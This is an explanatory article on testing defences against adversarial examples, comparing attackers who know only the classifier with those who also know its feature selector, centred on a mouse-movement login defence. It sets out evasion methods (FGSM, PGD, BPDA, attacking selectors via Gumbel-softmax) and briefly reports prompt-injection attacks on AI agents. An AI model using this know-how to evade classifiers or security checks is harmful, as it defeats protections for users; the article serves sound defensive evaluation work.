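# Attacker knowledge in testing classifier defences: seeing the classifier alone, or the classifier and its feature selector

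## Two-stage classifiers and what an attacker may know

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a login attempt "owner" or "impostor". In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning. Many defences against evasion add a program that removes part of the input or cleans all of it before it reaches the classifier. Researchers who test such a defence have to decide whether their simulated attacker knows about this program, and the measured robustness can depend heavily on that decision.

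The altered inputs are usually called adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines them by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, whether or not the classifier makes one. If the definition required a mistake, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

Most evasion attacks borrow the machinery of training. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss $L(f(x), y)$, a number that grows as the output of the classifier $f$ on the input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. An attacker with a copy of the network holds the weights still and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

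$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the input back inside the limit the tester has set. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used this kind of procedure on malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), following the gradient to lower the detector's score until the file passed as harmless.

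### Budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and a classifier that answered "truck" would be right. Testers therefore fix a perturbation budget, a set $B(x)$ of altered inputs that count as fair versions of $x$. This set usually contains every $x'$ within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the choice of distance measure determines what kind of tampering the test allows.

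Some budgets limit the size of the change. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every feature, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. A common limit for small colour images is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change one feature a lot by changing the others less.

An $\ell_0$ budget instead limits how many features the attacker changes, but not by how much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest it for yes-or-no features, where a small change has no meaning. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can swap only so many words before the message stops making sense. The login defence of Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*,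 reads ten mouse movements, and the attacker may replace one of them.

Researchers use these limits partly for convenience. Goodfellow calls the norm-bounded contest a toy game, useful for basic research because the correct label of a slightly altered image is known without anyone having to relabel it, but a poor model of most real attacks. A robustness figure is also meaningless unless the limit is stated. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guess.

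### The stage in front

The defended system is $f(s(x))$, where the first stage $s$ acts on the input $x$ and the classifier $f$ labels the output. Papers use different letters, but the composition is standard. Three designs for $s$ behave differently under attack.

A *fixed feature subset* keeps the same features for every input. It can be written as $s(x) = m \odot x$, where $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that the designer chooses before deployment and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. An attacker's changes to a feature with a zero in $m$ never reach the classifier.

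If the selector uses a *subset chosen afresh for each input*, the mask is a function of the input, $s(x) = M(x) \odot x$. Qin and colleagues' selector works this way. It takes in all ten mouse movements of a login attempt and passes on only a few, four in their worked example. It is trained to choose movements that are both informative and hard to imitate. Altering a feature changes its value and may also change which features the selector passes on.

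A *cleaning transformation* rewrites the whole input rather than dropping parts of it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five of these on photographs, including JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from a library of small patches cut from clean images. Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images, expecting its output to be closer to normal images than its input was. Cleaning must leave ordinary images recognisable, so $s(x)$ stays close to $x$, and some of the attacker's change may survive in weakened form.

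"Selector" fits the two masking designs; "preprocessor" covers all three.

### Two attackers

The classifier-only attacker has complete knowledge of $f$, weights included, and does not know $s$. The full-knowledge attacker has both. What separates them in practice is the function each one tries to push upward:

$$\text{classifier-only:}\quad \max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{full-knowledge:}\quad \max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f(s(x')), y\big)$$

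The tester scores both attackers the same way, by feeding each one's $x'$ into the defended system and checking whether $f(s(x'))$ equals $y$. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the system classifies correctly. The gap between the two attackers is robust accuracy against the classifier-only attacker minus robust accuracy against the full-knowledge attacker.

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, observe that the classifier-only test is a transfer attack, meaning an attack built against one model (here, the bare classifier) and used on another (the two-stage system). The attack's success depends on how closely $f(s(\cdot))$ resembles $f(\cdot)$ around the input.

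The type of budget also matters. Suppose the attacker may change one feature out of ten and the selector is a fixed mask that keeps four. If an attacker who sees only the classifier changes one of the six discarded features, the attack has no effect because the classifier's input stays the same. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the same attacker would change all ten features slightly, and four of those changes would reach the classifier.

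### What papers call them

Papers name these attackers inconsistently. "Gray-box" is the most common label for the classifier-only attacker. Guo and colleagues use it, as does *DAFAR* (2021), a paper on detecting attacks with an added network. Two surveys also use it, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021). But Meng calls the same attacker "blackbox" and reserves "graybox" for one who knows everything except the defence's parameters. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023), the gray-box attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only its secret key. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies the word to partial knowledge of the network, such as its architecture without its weights. *Adversarial Defense based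 on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) includes a "gray-box" variant that reverses the classifier-only case, building the attack on both stages and scoring it on the classifier alone.

The term "white-box" can also be ambiguous. *AuxBlocks* (Yu, Yu and Li, 2019) uses it both for an attacker who sees only the classifier and for one who also sees the defence, calling the first "static" and the second "adaptive". *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) discusses detectors deployed along with a classifier, and describes one attacker as white box towards the classifier and black box towards the detector. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls an attacker unaware of any defence "oblivious".

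| Paper | Knows $f$ only | Knows $f$ and the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | gray-box | white-box |
| *DAFAR* | gray-box | white-box, adaptive, defense-aware |
| Yu and colleagues | static, partial white-box | adaptive, full white-box |
| Meng | blackbox | whitebox |
| Carlini and colleagues | zero-knowledge | white-box |
| Miller and colleagues | white box to the classifier, black box to the detector | white box |

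To learn which test a paper ran, a reader has to check which function the attack optimised rather than rely on the label. The term "adaptive" needs the same care. Strictly, an adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Designing one takes effort as well as knowledge of the defence, and an attacker with that knowledge may still run a stock attack. Some papers separately test attackers with intermediate knowledge, such as one who knows the selector's design but not its weights.

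### Why more knowledge cannot hurt the attacker

Fix the defended system, the budget and an input $x$, and let $x'_c$ be the altered input that the classifier-only attacker produces. The full-knowledge attacker knows $f$ as well, so they can run the same computation and obtain $x'_c$ too. They can then pass it through $f(s(\cdot))$ on their own machine. If it fools the system, they submit it; if it fails, they go on searching the rest of $B(x)$. On no input does the best full-knowledge attack do worse, and averaging over all inputs gives

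$$R_{\text{full}} \le R_{\text{classifier-only}},$$

where $R_{\text{full}}$ is robust accuracy against the best possible full-knowledge attack. The true gap is therefore zero or positive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, make the equivalent point when they call the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one.

Finding the most damaging point in $B(x)$ is usually intractable for a neural network, and real attacks are searches that may stall early. A successful attack proves that the input is vulnerable, but a failed one proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which no permitted alteration works. The classifier-only score is also an upper bound on the true figure, but usually a looser one.

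A full-knowledge attack can be weak because it needs a gradient through $s$, and a stage that switches features on and off or rounds pixel values may not provide a usable one. Athalye and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces such a stage with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. A weak full-knowledge attack makes the measured gap too small and can even make it negative. Since the true gap cannot be negative, Athalye and colleagues treat a negative result as a symptom of a faulty attack.

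Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which cleans images with a diffusion model, shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. On the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, one version kept 92.30% robust accuracy against the classifier-only attack and 90.59% against an attack using BPDA. Against PGD with a closer approximation to the gradient of the whole system, it kept 67.68%, nearly 25 points below the classifier-only score. They changed the defence's settings between the tests, which may explain part of the drop.

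### Knowledge, capability and chance

The ordering argument holds only if both attackers have the same budget. Knowledge, the information an attacker can compute with, is separate from capability, which is what they can do to the input. Biggio and colleagues give their better- and worse-informed attackers the same maximum distance, and vary that distance separately. If the full-knowledge attacker also had a larger budget, a tester could not attribute the difference in results to knowledge.

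An attacker's capability also has limits that no distance measure captures. An attacker who disguises a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove any. Someone attacking the mouse-movement login has to perform the computed movement by hand, so Qin and colleagues add random noise to the ideal movement to imitate the resulting inaccuracy, which knowing how the selector works does not reduce.

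Some stages are random by design and need separate treatment. Meng trains several autoencoders and picks one at random when an input arrives; one of Guo and colleagues' transformations keeps a random set of pixels and reconstructs the rest. Let $s_r$ be such a stage, where $r$ is the random draw. An attacker with full knowledge, in Athalye and colleagues' sense, knows the algorithm and the probability of each draw, but not which draw a given input will get. The attacker therefore looks for an $x'$ that does well on average over $r$, a method called expectation over transformation. The ordering argument still holds when average success replaces certain success.

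Carlini and colleagues accept fresh random draws as a legitimate secret. They set two conditions for secrets in general: the defender must be able to replace a leaked secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector that the defender adds to every output, since anyone who compares the observed output with the expected one can find the vector and subtract it. A mask that a defender draws at random once and uses for every login is not a fresh draw either, so it would have to meet both conditions before a tester could fairly withhold it from the full-knowledge attacker.

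## A mouse-movement login defence tested against both attackers

Qin and colleagues tested their login defence against an attacker who knows only the authenticator and against one who also knows the selector. Both tests used the same users, selectors and one-movement budget, so the difference between the two scores is a fairly direct estimate of what the defence gains from the attacker not knowing the selector.

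The data come from an earlier project on mouse-based login, described in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Kinesthetic Intelligence* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one people each performed a fixed task of ten consecutive mouse movements at least 66 times. Each movement had a set start and end point. Qin and colleagues convert the cursor positions into velocities, which gave better classification, and represent each movement by 160 pairs of horizontal and vertical velocity. One login attempt is therefore a list of 3,200 numbers.

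They trained 18 authenticators, each with one person as the owner and the other 17 as impostors. The remaining three people served only as attackers, so no authenticator was trained on their movements. In an attack, one of the three makes an ordinary attempt of ten movements, and a computed movement replaces one of them. The computed movement only has to make the authenticator accept the attempt as the owner's. Unlike an altered photograph, it does not have to look like anything in particular to a human observer.

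One movement can be enough because behavioural authenticators have to tolerate mismatches, since people never move a mouse the same way twice. A very good match on part of the attempt may therefore make up for a poor match on the rest. Qin and colleagues compare this to "OR" logic, whereas a password check, which requires every character to match, uses "AND" logic.

### Training the selector

The selector is a neural network that scores each movement, and Qin and colleagues trained versions that keep the two, three, four or five highest-scoring ones. The training method extends one that Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* for explaining classifier decisions. That paper addresses two ways a search for a classifier's important features can go wrong. A classifier trained on complete inputs may behave arbitrarily when parts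 are missing, so a feature can look important only because deleting it produces a strange input. Retraining the classifier on partial inputs avoids this but allows the selector to encode the answer in its choice of features. In a test on modified mouse data, one older method reached 97% accuracy while selecting none of the points that distinguished the two classes.

The login selector's loss has three parts:

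$$L = (1-\alpha)\,l_1 - \alpha\, l_2 + \beta\, l_3$$

The first part, $l_1$, measures how well the kept movements support a correct decision. The training program fills the gaps left by the dropped movements with values drawn from the training data, and a second network rebuilds a full attempt from the result. The authenticator's error on that rebuilt attempt is $l_1$. The second part, $l_2$, is the same error computed from the dropped movements. Subtracting it rewards the selector for leaving nothing useful in the dropped movements, which makes the signalling trick harder. The weight $\alpha$ is the fraction of movements kept.

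The third part is new in the login study. A generator trained against the authenticator forges all ten movements of an attempt, the program adds noise to imitate an unsteady hand, and the selector chooses which of these movements to keep. The error $l_3$ is high when the authenticator then accepts the forgery. Minimising it should steer the selector away from movements that the owner performs inconsistently, because the authenticator accepts a wide range of values for them, so a rough imitation will pass. Such a movement may still help to identify the owner, so avoiding it loses some accuracy on ordinary logins.

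The weight $\beta$ controls that trade-off. Qin and colleagues chose the value with the highest rejection rate on adversarial samples, among those that kept validation accuracy close to that of a basic selector trained without $l_3$. They do not say whether the same samples were also used in the final test. If they were, the final scores are somewhat inflated.

### Imitation by hand

Qin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every velocity value to imitate an unsteady hand. They took the amount of noise from a motor-control study, *Handedness Matters for Motor Control But Not for Prediction* (Mathew, Sarlegna and colleagues, 2019), in which 14 right-handed people used a joystick to follow an unpredictable target on a screen. With the right hand, the cursor was on average 1.98 cm from the target. Qin and colleagues summarise the tracking data as a ratio, with average distance $\bar d$ equal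 to one eighth of average speed $\bar v$.

They then work backwards to the velocity noise. If each velocity value has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the errors accumulate, and after $i$ points the cursor's position has an error with standard deviation $\sqrt{i}\,\sigma$. The average size of a Gaussian error is about 0.8 of its standard deviation, so over a movement of 160 points

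$$\bar d \approx \frac{0.8}{160}\,\sigma\sum_{i=1}^{160}\sqrt{i} \approx 6.78\,\sigma, \qquad\text{and with } \bar d = \frac{\bar v}{8}, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.0184\,\bar v.$$

This derivation appears to omit a conversion from samples to seconds. The ratio of one eighth is in seconds, because it divides a distance by a speed, but the sum counts samples. For a movement that lasts one second at 16 cm per second, the joystick ratio implies an average error of 2 cm, but noise of $0.0184\,\bar v$ produces an average error of roughly a tenth of a millimetre. The simulated forger is therefore far steadier than the people in the joystick experiment, reproducing a velocity profile to within about 2% of the average speed at each of 160 points.

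Other differences, however, favour the forger. Mathew and colleagues' participants had two or three practice trials and could not know where the target would go, whereas a forger can rehearse one fixed movement for days. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that practice would call for a different noise level. There is good evidence from typing, another behavioural biometric, that practice matters. Tey, Gupta and Gao (2017), in *I can be You*, trained 84 people to imitate a victim's typing rhythm with on-screen feedback. Although the imitators knew only the victim's average timings, training raised the share of their attempts that the system accepted from 0.24 to 0.63 with an easy password and from 0.20 to 0.42 with a hard one. With full information, the 14 best imitators reached 0.99 on both. These figures do not carry over directly to mouse movements, because that system checks only 15 timings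 for an eight-character password, while a single mouse movement contains 320 velocity values. They suggest, though, that a fixed noise level is a poor stand-in for a motivated person with a training tool.

The noise is also relevant only if a person moves the mouse by hand. Tey and colleagues point out that an automated system could deliver a typing pattern if the login system does not verify that its input comes from a person. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, consider an attacker who has compromised the owner's computer, recorded the owner's mouse use, and generates whole trajectories in software. If the login system accepts such input, the attacker would not need to imitate anything by hand. Their attacker is weaker in another respect, because it has no access to the authenticator or its decisions.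 Tan and colleagues call full access to a victim's model "highly unrealistic". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually have less access, but argue that a defence that works against unlimited access should also work against limited access.

### The two attacks

For each authenticator, Qin and colleagues train ten generators, one for each position in the task. Each generator learns to produce a movement that, with noise added, makes the authenticator accept the attempt. The first attack uses the generator with the lowest rejection rate. The selector may discard the forged movement before it reaches the authenticator.

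In the second attack, the attacker chooses a generator in the same way, but only from those whose movement the selector will keep. If the selector keeps three movements, the attacker has three generators to choose from. The generators are the same in both attacks, so knowing the selector changes which movement the attacker forges but not how they forge it.

Qin and colleagues report the results as a "true positive rate", which is the share of attack samples that the system recognises and rejects. This is the robust accuracy of the defended system, so a higher rate is better for the defender. The table gives averages over the 18 authenticators. The last column is calculated from the study's averages and does not appear in the study itself.

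| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Attacks rejected, authenticator known | Attacks rejected, selector also known | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selector, all ten movements | 0.913 | 0.048 | n/a | n/a |
| Selector keeps 2 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.384 | 50% |
| Selector keeps 3 | 0.751 | 0.674 | 0.316 | 57% |
| Selector keeps 4 | 0.809 | 0.658 | 0.303 | 58% |
| Selector keeps 5 | 0.851 | 0.463 | 0.284 | 43% |
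| Adversarial training | 0.876 | 0.195 | n/a | n/a |
| Defensive distillation | 0.896 | 0.118 | n/a | n/a |

The last two rows show rival defences that don't use a selector. Adversarial training retrains the authenticator on examples that include forged attempts. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's output scores, which makes the second network less sensitive to small changes in the input.

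When the selector keeps two movements, it raises the rejection rate from 0.048 to 0.724, a gain of 0.676. Once the attacker avoids the discarded movements, the rate falls by 0.340, half of the gain. Across the four selector sizes, the loss is between 43% and 58% of the gain. Even against this attacker, the defended system rejects six to eight times as many attacks as the undefended one. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the selector forcing the attacker onto movements that are harder to imitate.

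An authenticator that rejected everyone would score 1.0 under attack, so part of the selector's gain could come from a stricter system. Accuracy without attack falls from 0.913 to 0.702 when the selector keeps two movements, and Qin and colleagues do not report how much of this drop comes from owners turned away and how much from impostors let in. For user 12, the two-movement system rejected every sample in the first attack, but its accuracy on ordinary attempts was only 0.647. Qin and colleagues left each authenticator's decision threshold at its default value. They also plot the trade-off between catching attackers and rejecting the owner across all thresholds. The selector still helps in that plot, but the plot covers only one owner.

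The original authenticator may also behave oddly because, in Qin and colleagues' diagram of the working system, it receives the kept movements directly, without the rebuilding step used in training. They warned against this in their 2023 paper, because a classifier trained on complete inputs can respond arbitrarily to incomplete ones. If the authenticator tends to treat a partly empty attempt as an impostor's, the defence's scores against both attacks will look better than they should. The rejection rate for the three attackers' unaltered attempts, passed through the same selector, would help to show whether this happens, but the results do not include it.

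### Comparison with the other defences

Qin and colleagues compared defences with one-tailed paired t-tests over the 18 authenticators. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if there were no real one. Against adversarial training, the selector's advantage in the first attack is clear at every size:

| Movements kept | p-value, authenticator known | p-value, selector also known |
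|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.243 |

Under the second attack, none of the four comparisons with adversarial training reaches the usual 0.05 significance level, and only the two-movement selector meets the looser 0.1 level that Qin and colleagues use. They describe the five-movement selector as improving on adversarial training by 45.6% in this worst case, which is the difference between 0.284 and 0.195, with a p-value of 0.243. The second attack therefore leaves the ranking uncertain, whereas the first alone would have made the selector look clearly better. Adversarial training also has the higher accuracy on ordinary logins. The selector's advantage over defensive distillation has stronger statistical support, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.040 under the second attack.

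Three of the 18 users account for about four fifths of adversarial training's average rejection rate. Their rates are 0.991, 1 and 0.849, while the mean for the other 15 is about 0.04. A selector would beat adversarial training easily for most users and lose badly for a few, which partly explains the weak p-values.

Compared with the basic selector, adding the new third loss term raises the rejection rate under the first attack by between 0.060 and 0.089. Under the second attack, the gain is 0.067 with two movements and 0.039 with five, but with three movements the basic selector does slightly better, at 0.327 against 0.316. Most of the protection therefore comes from simply discarding movements. For 12 of the 18 users, the two selectors have identical scores in every attack test, to three decimal places, so the entire measured benefit of the third term comes from the other six. For ten of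 those 12, accuracy without attack also matches, as expected if both selectors learned to make the same choices. The remaining two, users 13 and 18, are harder to explain because their accuracies without attack differ between the selectors, in one case 0.490 against 0.804, while all their attack scores match.

### Whether the second attack was the strongest available

In 11 of the 72 combinations of user and selector size, the defended system rejected a larger share of samples in the second attack than in the first, even though extra knowledge cannot make the best available attack worse. The rejection rate rose from 0.511 to 0.734 for user 9 with two movements kept, and from 0 to 0.233 for user 2 with five kept. The largest increase was for user 16 with five kept, from 0.004 to 0.307.

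Two mechanisms could produce these reversals. The attacker's own movement may happen to suit the authenticator better than the forged one, in which case replacing a movement the selector discards does less harm to the attack. A discarded forged movement may also have an effect by changing which other movements the selector keeps. The published results do not distinguish between the two mechanisms.

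An attacker who knows the selector can at least run both attacks on a copy of the system and use the better one for each user. Recalculating the average rejection rates this way from the user-by-user results lowers them from 0.384, 0.316, 0.303 and 0.284 to 0.370, 0.315, 0.301 and 0.252. The change is small except with five movements kept, where the share of the gain lost rises from 43% to 51%. Across the four sizes, that share now ranges from 51% to 58%.

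A slightly more thorough attacker would try all ten generators against the complete system for each attempt and submit the best result, which takes ten trial runs and no new training. This attack would still be limited, because the generators were trained to fool an authenticator that sees all ten movements, while the authenticator in the defended system sees the forged movement alongside only one to four others. A movement optimised for that setting would probably be different. It could also be designed to influence the selector, for instance by making the selector keep the movements in which the attacker already resembles the owner.

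Such an optimisation needs a gradient through the selector's hard choice between keeping and dropping a movement. Qin and colleagues needed such a gradient to train the selector, so their 2023 method replaces the hard choice, only during training, with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, which gives each movement a weight between 0 and 1. An attacker with the selector's weights could use the same approximation to train a generator through both stages. The second attack does not do this, so its scores are upper bounds on the defended system's robustness to a full-knowledge attacker. The true gap between the two attackers is likely to be larger than the one in the table.

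Qin and colleagues suggest that the second attack can also represent someone who learns to forge several movements, since at least one forgery is then sure to reach the authenticator. That seems to overestimate the defence. In the experiment, the authenticator receives only one forged movement per attempt, but someone who had learned all the kept movements could forge every movement it receives.

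### Three attackers and 18 owners

Protection varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. With two movements kept, user 18's system rejected every sample in the second attack, while users 10, 11 and 14 had no protection. User 15's rejection rate never exceeded 0.034 in either attack at any selector size. Under the second attack, the systems of four or five of the 18 users, depending on selector size, accepted more than 95% of attack samples. Qin and colleagues note that the benefit is concentrated in certain authenticators, and explain that it depends on how much a user's most informative movements overlap with those hardest to imitate.

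The small number of attackers is a greater limitation. Many of the individual scores are at or very near 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, as they would be if each attacker's samples tended to succeed or fail together. If so, dozens of samples from one person may carry little more information than a single sample. Each authenticator has then in effect faced three trials, and a change in one attacker's result moves a user's score by a third. For user 8, the rejection rates in the first attack are 1, 0, 1 and 0 with two, three, four and five movements kept.

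The t-tests do not account for this. They treat the 18 authenticators as independent observations, but the same three people attack all of them, so one attacker's unusual way of moving a mouse can affect many of the scores at once. The p-values therefore give some indication of how the results might vary with other owners, but very little of how they might vary with other attackers.

The owners may not be typical either. According to ISU CyIO, a cybersecurity centre at Iowa State University, the wider login project trains legitimate users to work with a customised version of the machine. If the people in this data set had such training, their movements may be more consistent than those of ordinary computer users, and the selector depends on that consistency.

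There appears to be no later test by the same group that addresses these points. In December 2025 the computer-science bibliography DBLP listed the study by Qin and colleagues only as a preprint. A November 2025 publication list for their co-author George T. Amariucai has one paper for 2025, on measures of information leakage.

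## The case for testing against an attacker who sees only the classifier

The login selector that kept two movements rejected 72% of attacks when the attacker knew only the authenticator, and 38% when the attacker also knew the selector. Some researchers argue that testing against an attacker who knows only the classifier better predicts how a deployed system will perform. They say that attackers can often obtain the classifier but rarely the selector in front of it, and that most attackers reuse simple methods rather than design an attack for one target.

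### Public classifiers and private stages

Many companies build on models that anyone can download. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, but 75.5% said outsiders could not access the finished model. Only 4.1% reported the conditions for a white-box evasion attack, in which an outsider has the model and can submit inputs to it.

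By these figures, an attacker who has the deployed classifier's exact weights already knows more than most real outsiders, so a company could regard the classifier-only test as cautious. The survey does not show how often a classifier becomes public while its preprocessing stays secret, because Grosse and colleagues left preprocessing for later work.

Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send the file to a suitable malware scanner. Gmail was running the same weights that Google had published. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify a file 90% of the time. They then worked with Google engineers to put a private stage in front of the production classifier. This stage scrambles the input with one round of the AES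 cipher, using a secret key, and the classifier learns from scrambled files. An attacker who trained hundreds of substitute models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues accept that someone with the key and the weights could still defeat the defence, but they aimed to make the classifier hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

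Unlike the usual classifier-only attacker, theirs knew that a private stage existed and how it worked, but not its key. This extra knowledge made a difference in another of their experiments. Magika already has a simple selector, since it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and Nasr and colleagues tried hiding which bytes it reads. This worked well against an attacker with one substitute model, but the attacker's success rate rose above 90% with up to 4,096 substitutes trained on guessed positions. A determined attacker could cover the plausible positions because there were few enough of them, but there were too many possible keys to cover.

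*DAFAR* also gives a practical argument for the classifier-only test. Its defence adds a network that tries to rebuild the input image from the classifier's internal features. If the rebuilt image differs greatly from the original, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, it classifies the rebuilt image. *DAFAR* argues that confidentiality and product packaging make it hard for attackers to learn everything about a model and its defences. This is plausible, but packaging would also hide the classifier, so the argument supports the classifier-only test only where the classifier is already public.

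*DAFAR*'s other reason for leaving the added parts out of the threat model is that they can be installed and removed without affecting the classifier. This is convenient for the defender, but an attacker still has to get past whatever is installed. Removability would be a better argument if operators often replaced the add-on, because an attacker's knowledge of it would then go out of date. Replacing a stage can be much quicker than retraining a large classifier, but *DAFAR* trains the classifier and the added network together on a shared loss, so a replacement might not work as well with the same classifier. The paper defines a white-box attacker but reports no test against one.

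### How real attackers behave

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders should prioritise the attacks they are most likely to meet. They see value in defences that work "only" against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, likewise calls worst-case scenarios "an exception—not the norm".

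The argument can be put as a calculation. If a fraction $q$ of attacks come from people who know the selector, the share of attacks that the system rejects is

$$(1-q)\,R_{\text{classifier-only}} + q\,R_{\text{full}}.$$

For the two-movement login selector with $q = 0.1$, this comes to 0.69, close to the classifier-only figure of 0.72. The weak point is the assumption that $q$ stays at 0.1. If one skilled person publishes an attack on a popular selector, people who know nothing about selectors can use it too, and attackers' habit of reusing ready-made tools then weakens the defence.

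Some evidence suggests that attackers are as unsophisticated as this view assumes. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

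This sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss a page that fooled the detector into a confident "legitimate". An incident database has a similar problem, since a victim may never learn how an attack got through. Apruzzese and colleagues' own conclusion on whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later studies of phishing mostly agree. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 2.16 million phishing pages that fell into only 4,190 groups of look-alikes. This suggests heavy reuse, although pages that imitate the same login form would look alike anyway. They also inspected 6,000 pages that detectors had missed. For the four detectors that rely mainly on logos, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved a visible difference,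 such as a changed colour, added text or a missing logo. Some of these differences may not have been deliberate evasion, since the count includes outdated logos.

In other cases the logo looked right but scored below the detector's threshold for a match. Ji and colleagues consider this a possible sign of subtler manipulation, but the evidence is weak, because any page missed in this way must score below the threshold, whether or not anyone manipulated it.

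Attacks on language models also tend to be simple. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. According to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, the security group Cisco Talos studied real attackers' prompts in 2026 and found no sophisticated encoding. Attackers mostly just claimed to have permission. Google and the security company Forcepoint searched for web pages with hidden instructions to AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither found a sophisticated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, a sign of reuse here as well.

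These habits may be changing. Google's researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, measured a 32% rise in malicious prompt injections between November 2025 and February 2026. They expect attacks to become more sophisticated, partly because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes it cheaper. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware authors developing techniques to obstruct AI analysis. Most of the evidence that attackers are unsophisticated comes from a time when tailoring an attack took more skilled labour than it does now.

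The use of simple attacks also doesn't fully justify the classifier-only test, because an attacker can target the stage in front of the classifier without using gradients. Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can't recognize (yet)*, studied phishing detectors that take a screenshot of a page and compare it with pictures of well-known brands. Earlier robustness tests had concentrated on the comparison model. A simple trick that interfered with the screenshot instead cut the detection rate from 100% to 0% in the worst cases. The attacker didn't need the comparison model's weights and only had to know that the system takes a screenshot soon after a page opens.

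### Five transformations of photographs

The main historical example of a classifier-only evaluation is the work of Guo and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In their gray-box test, the attacker knew the network but not the defence. They considered this test demanding because in most practical settings an attacker does not have direct access even to the network.

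Three of the five transformations are simple. Cropping takes 30 random pieces of the photograph, enlarges each one and averages the classifier's predictions across them. Bit-depth reduction leaves only eight brightness levels per colour channel. JPEG compression discards fine detail.

Total variance minimisation randomly drops about half of the pixel values and then looks for the simplest image $z$ that agrees with the rest of the original image $x$:

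$$\min_z \; \lVert K \odot (z - x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here $K$ is 1 for a value the program keeps and 0 for one it drops. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to smoothness. An attacker's changes tend to be small and scattered. Removing them lowers the total variation and barely reduces agreement with the kept pixels, so they mostly disappear, along with some genuine texture.

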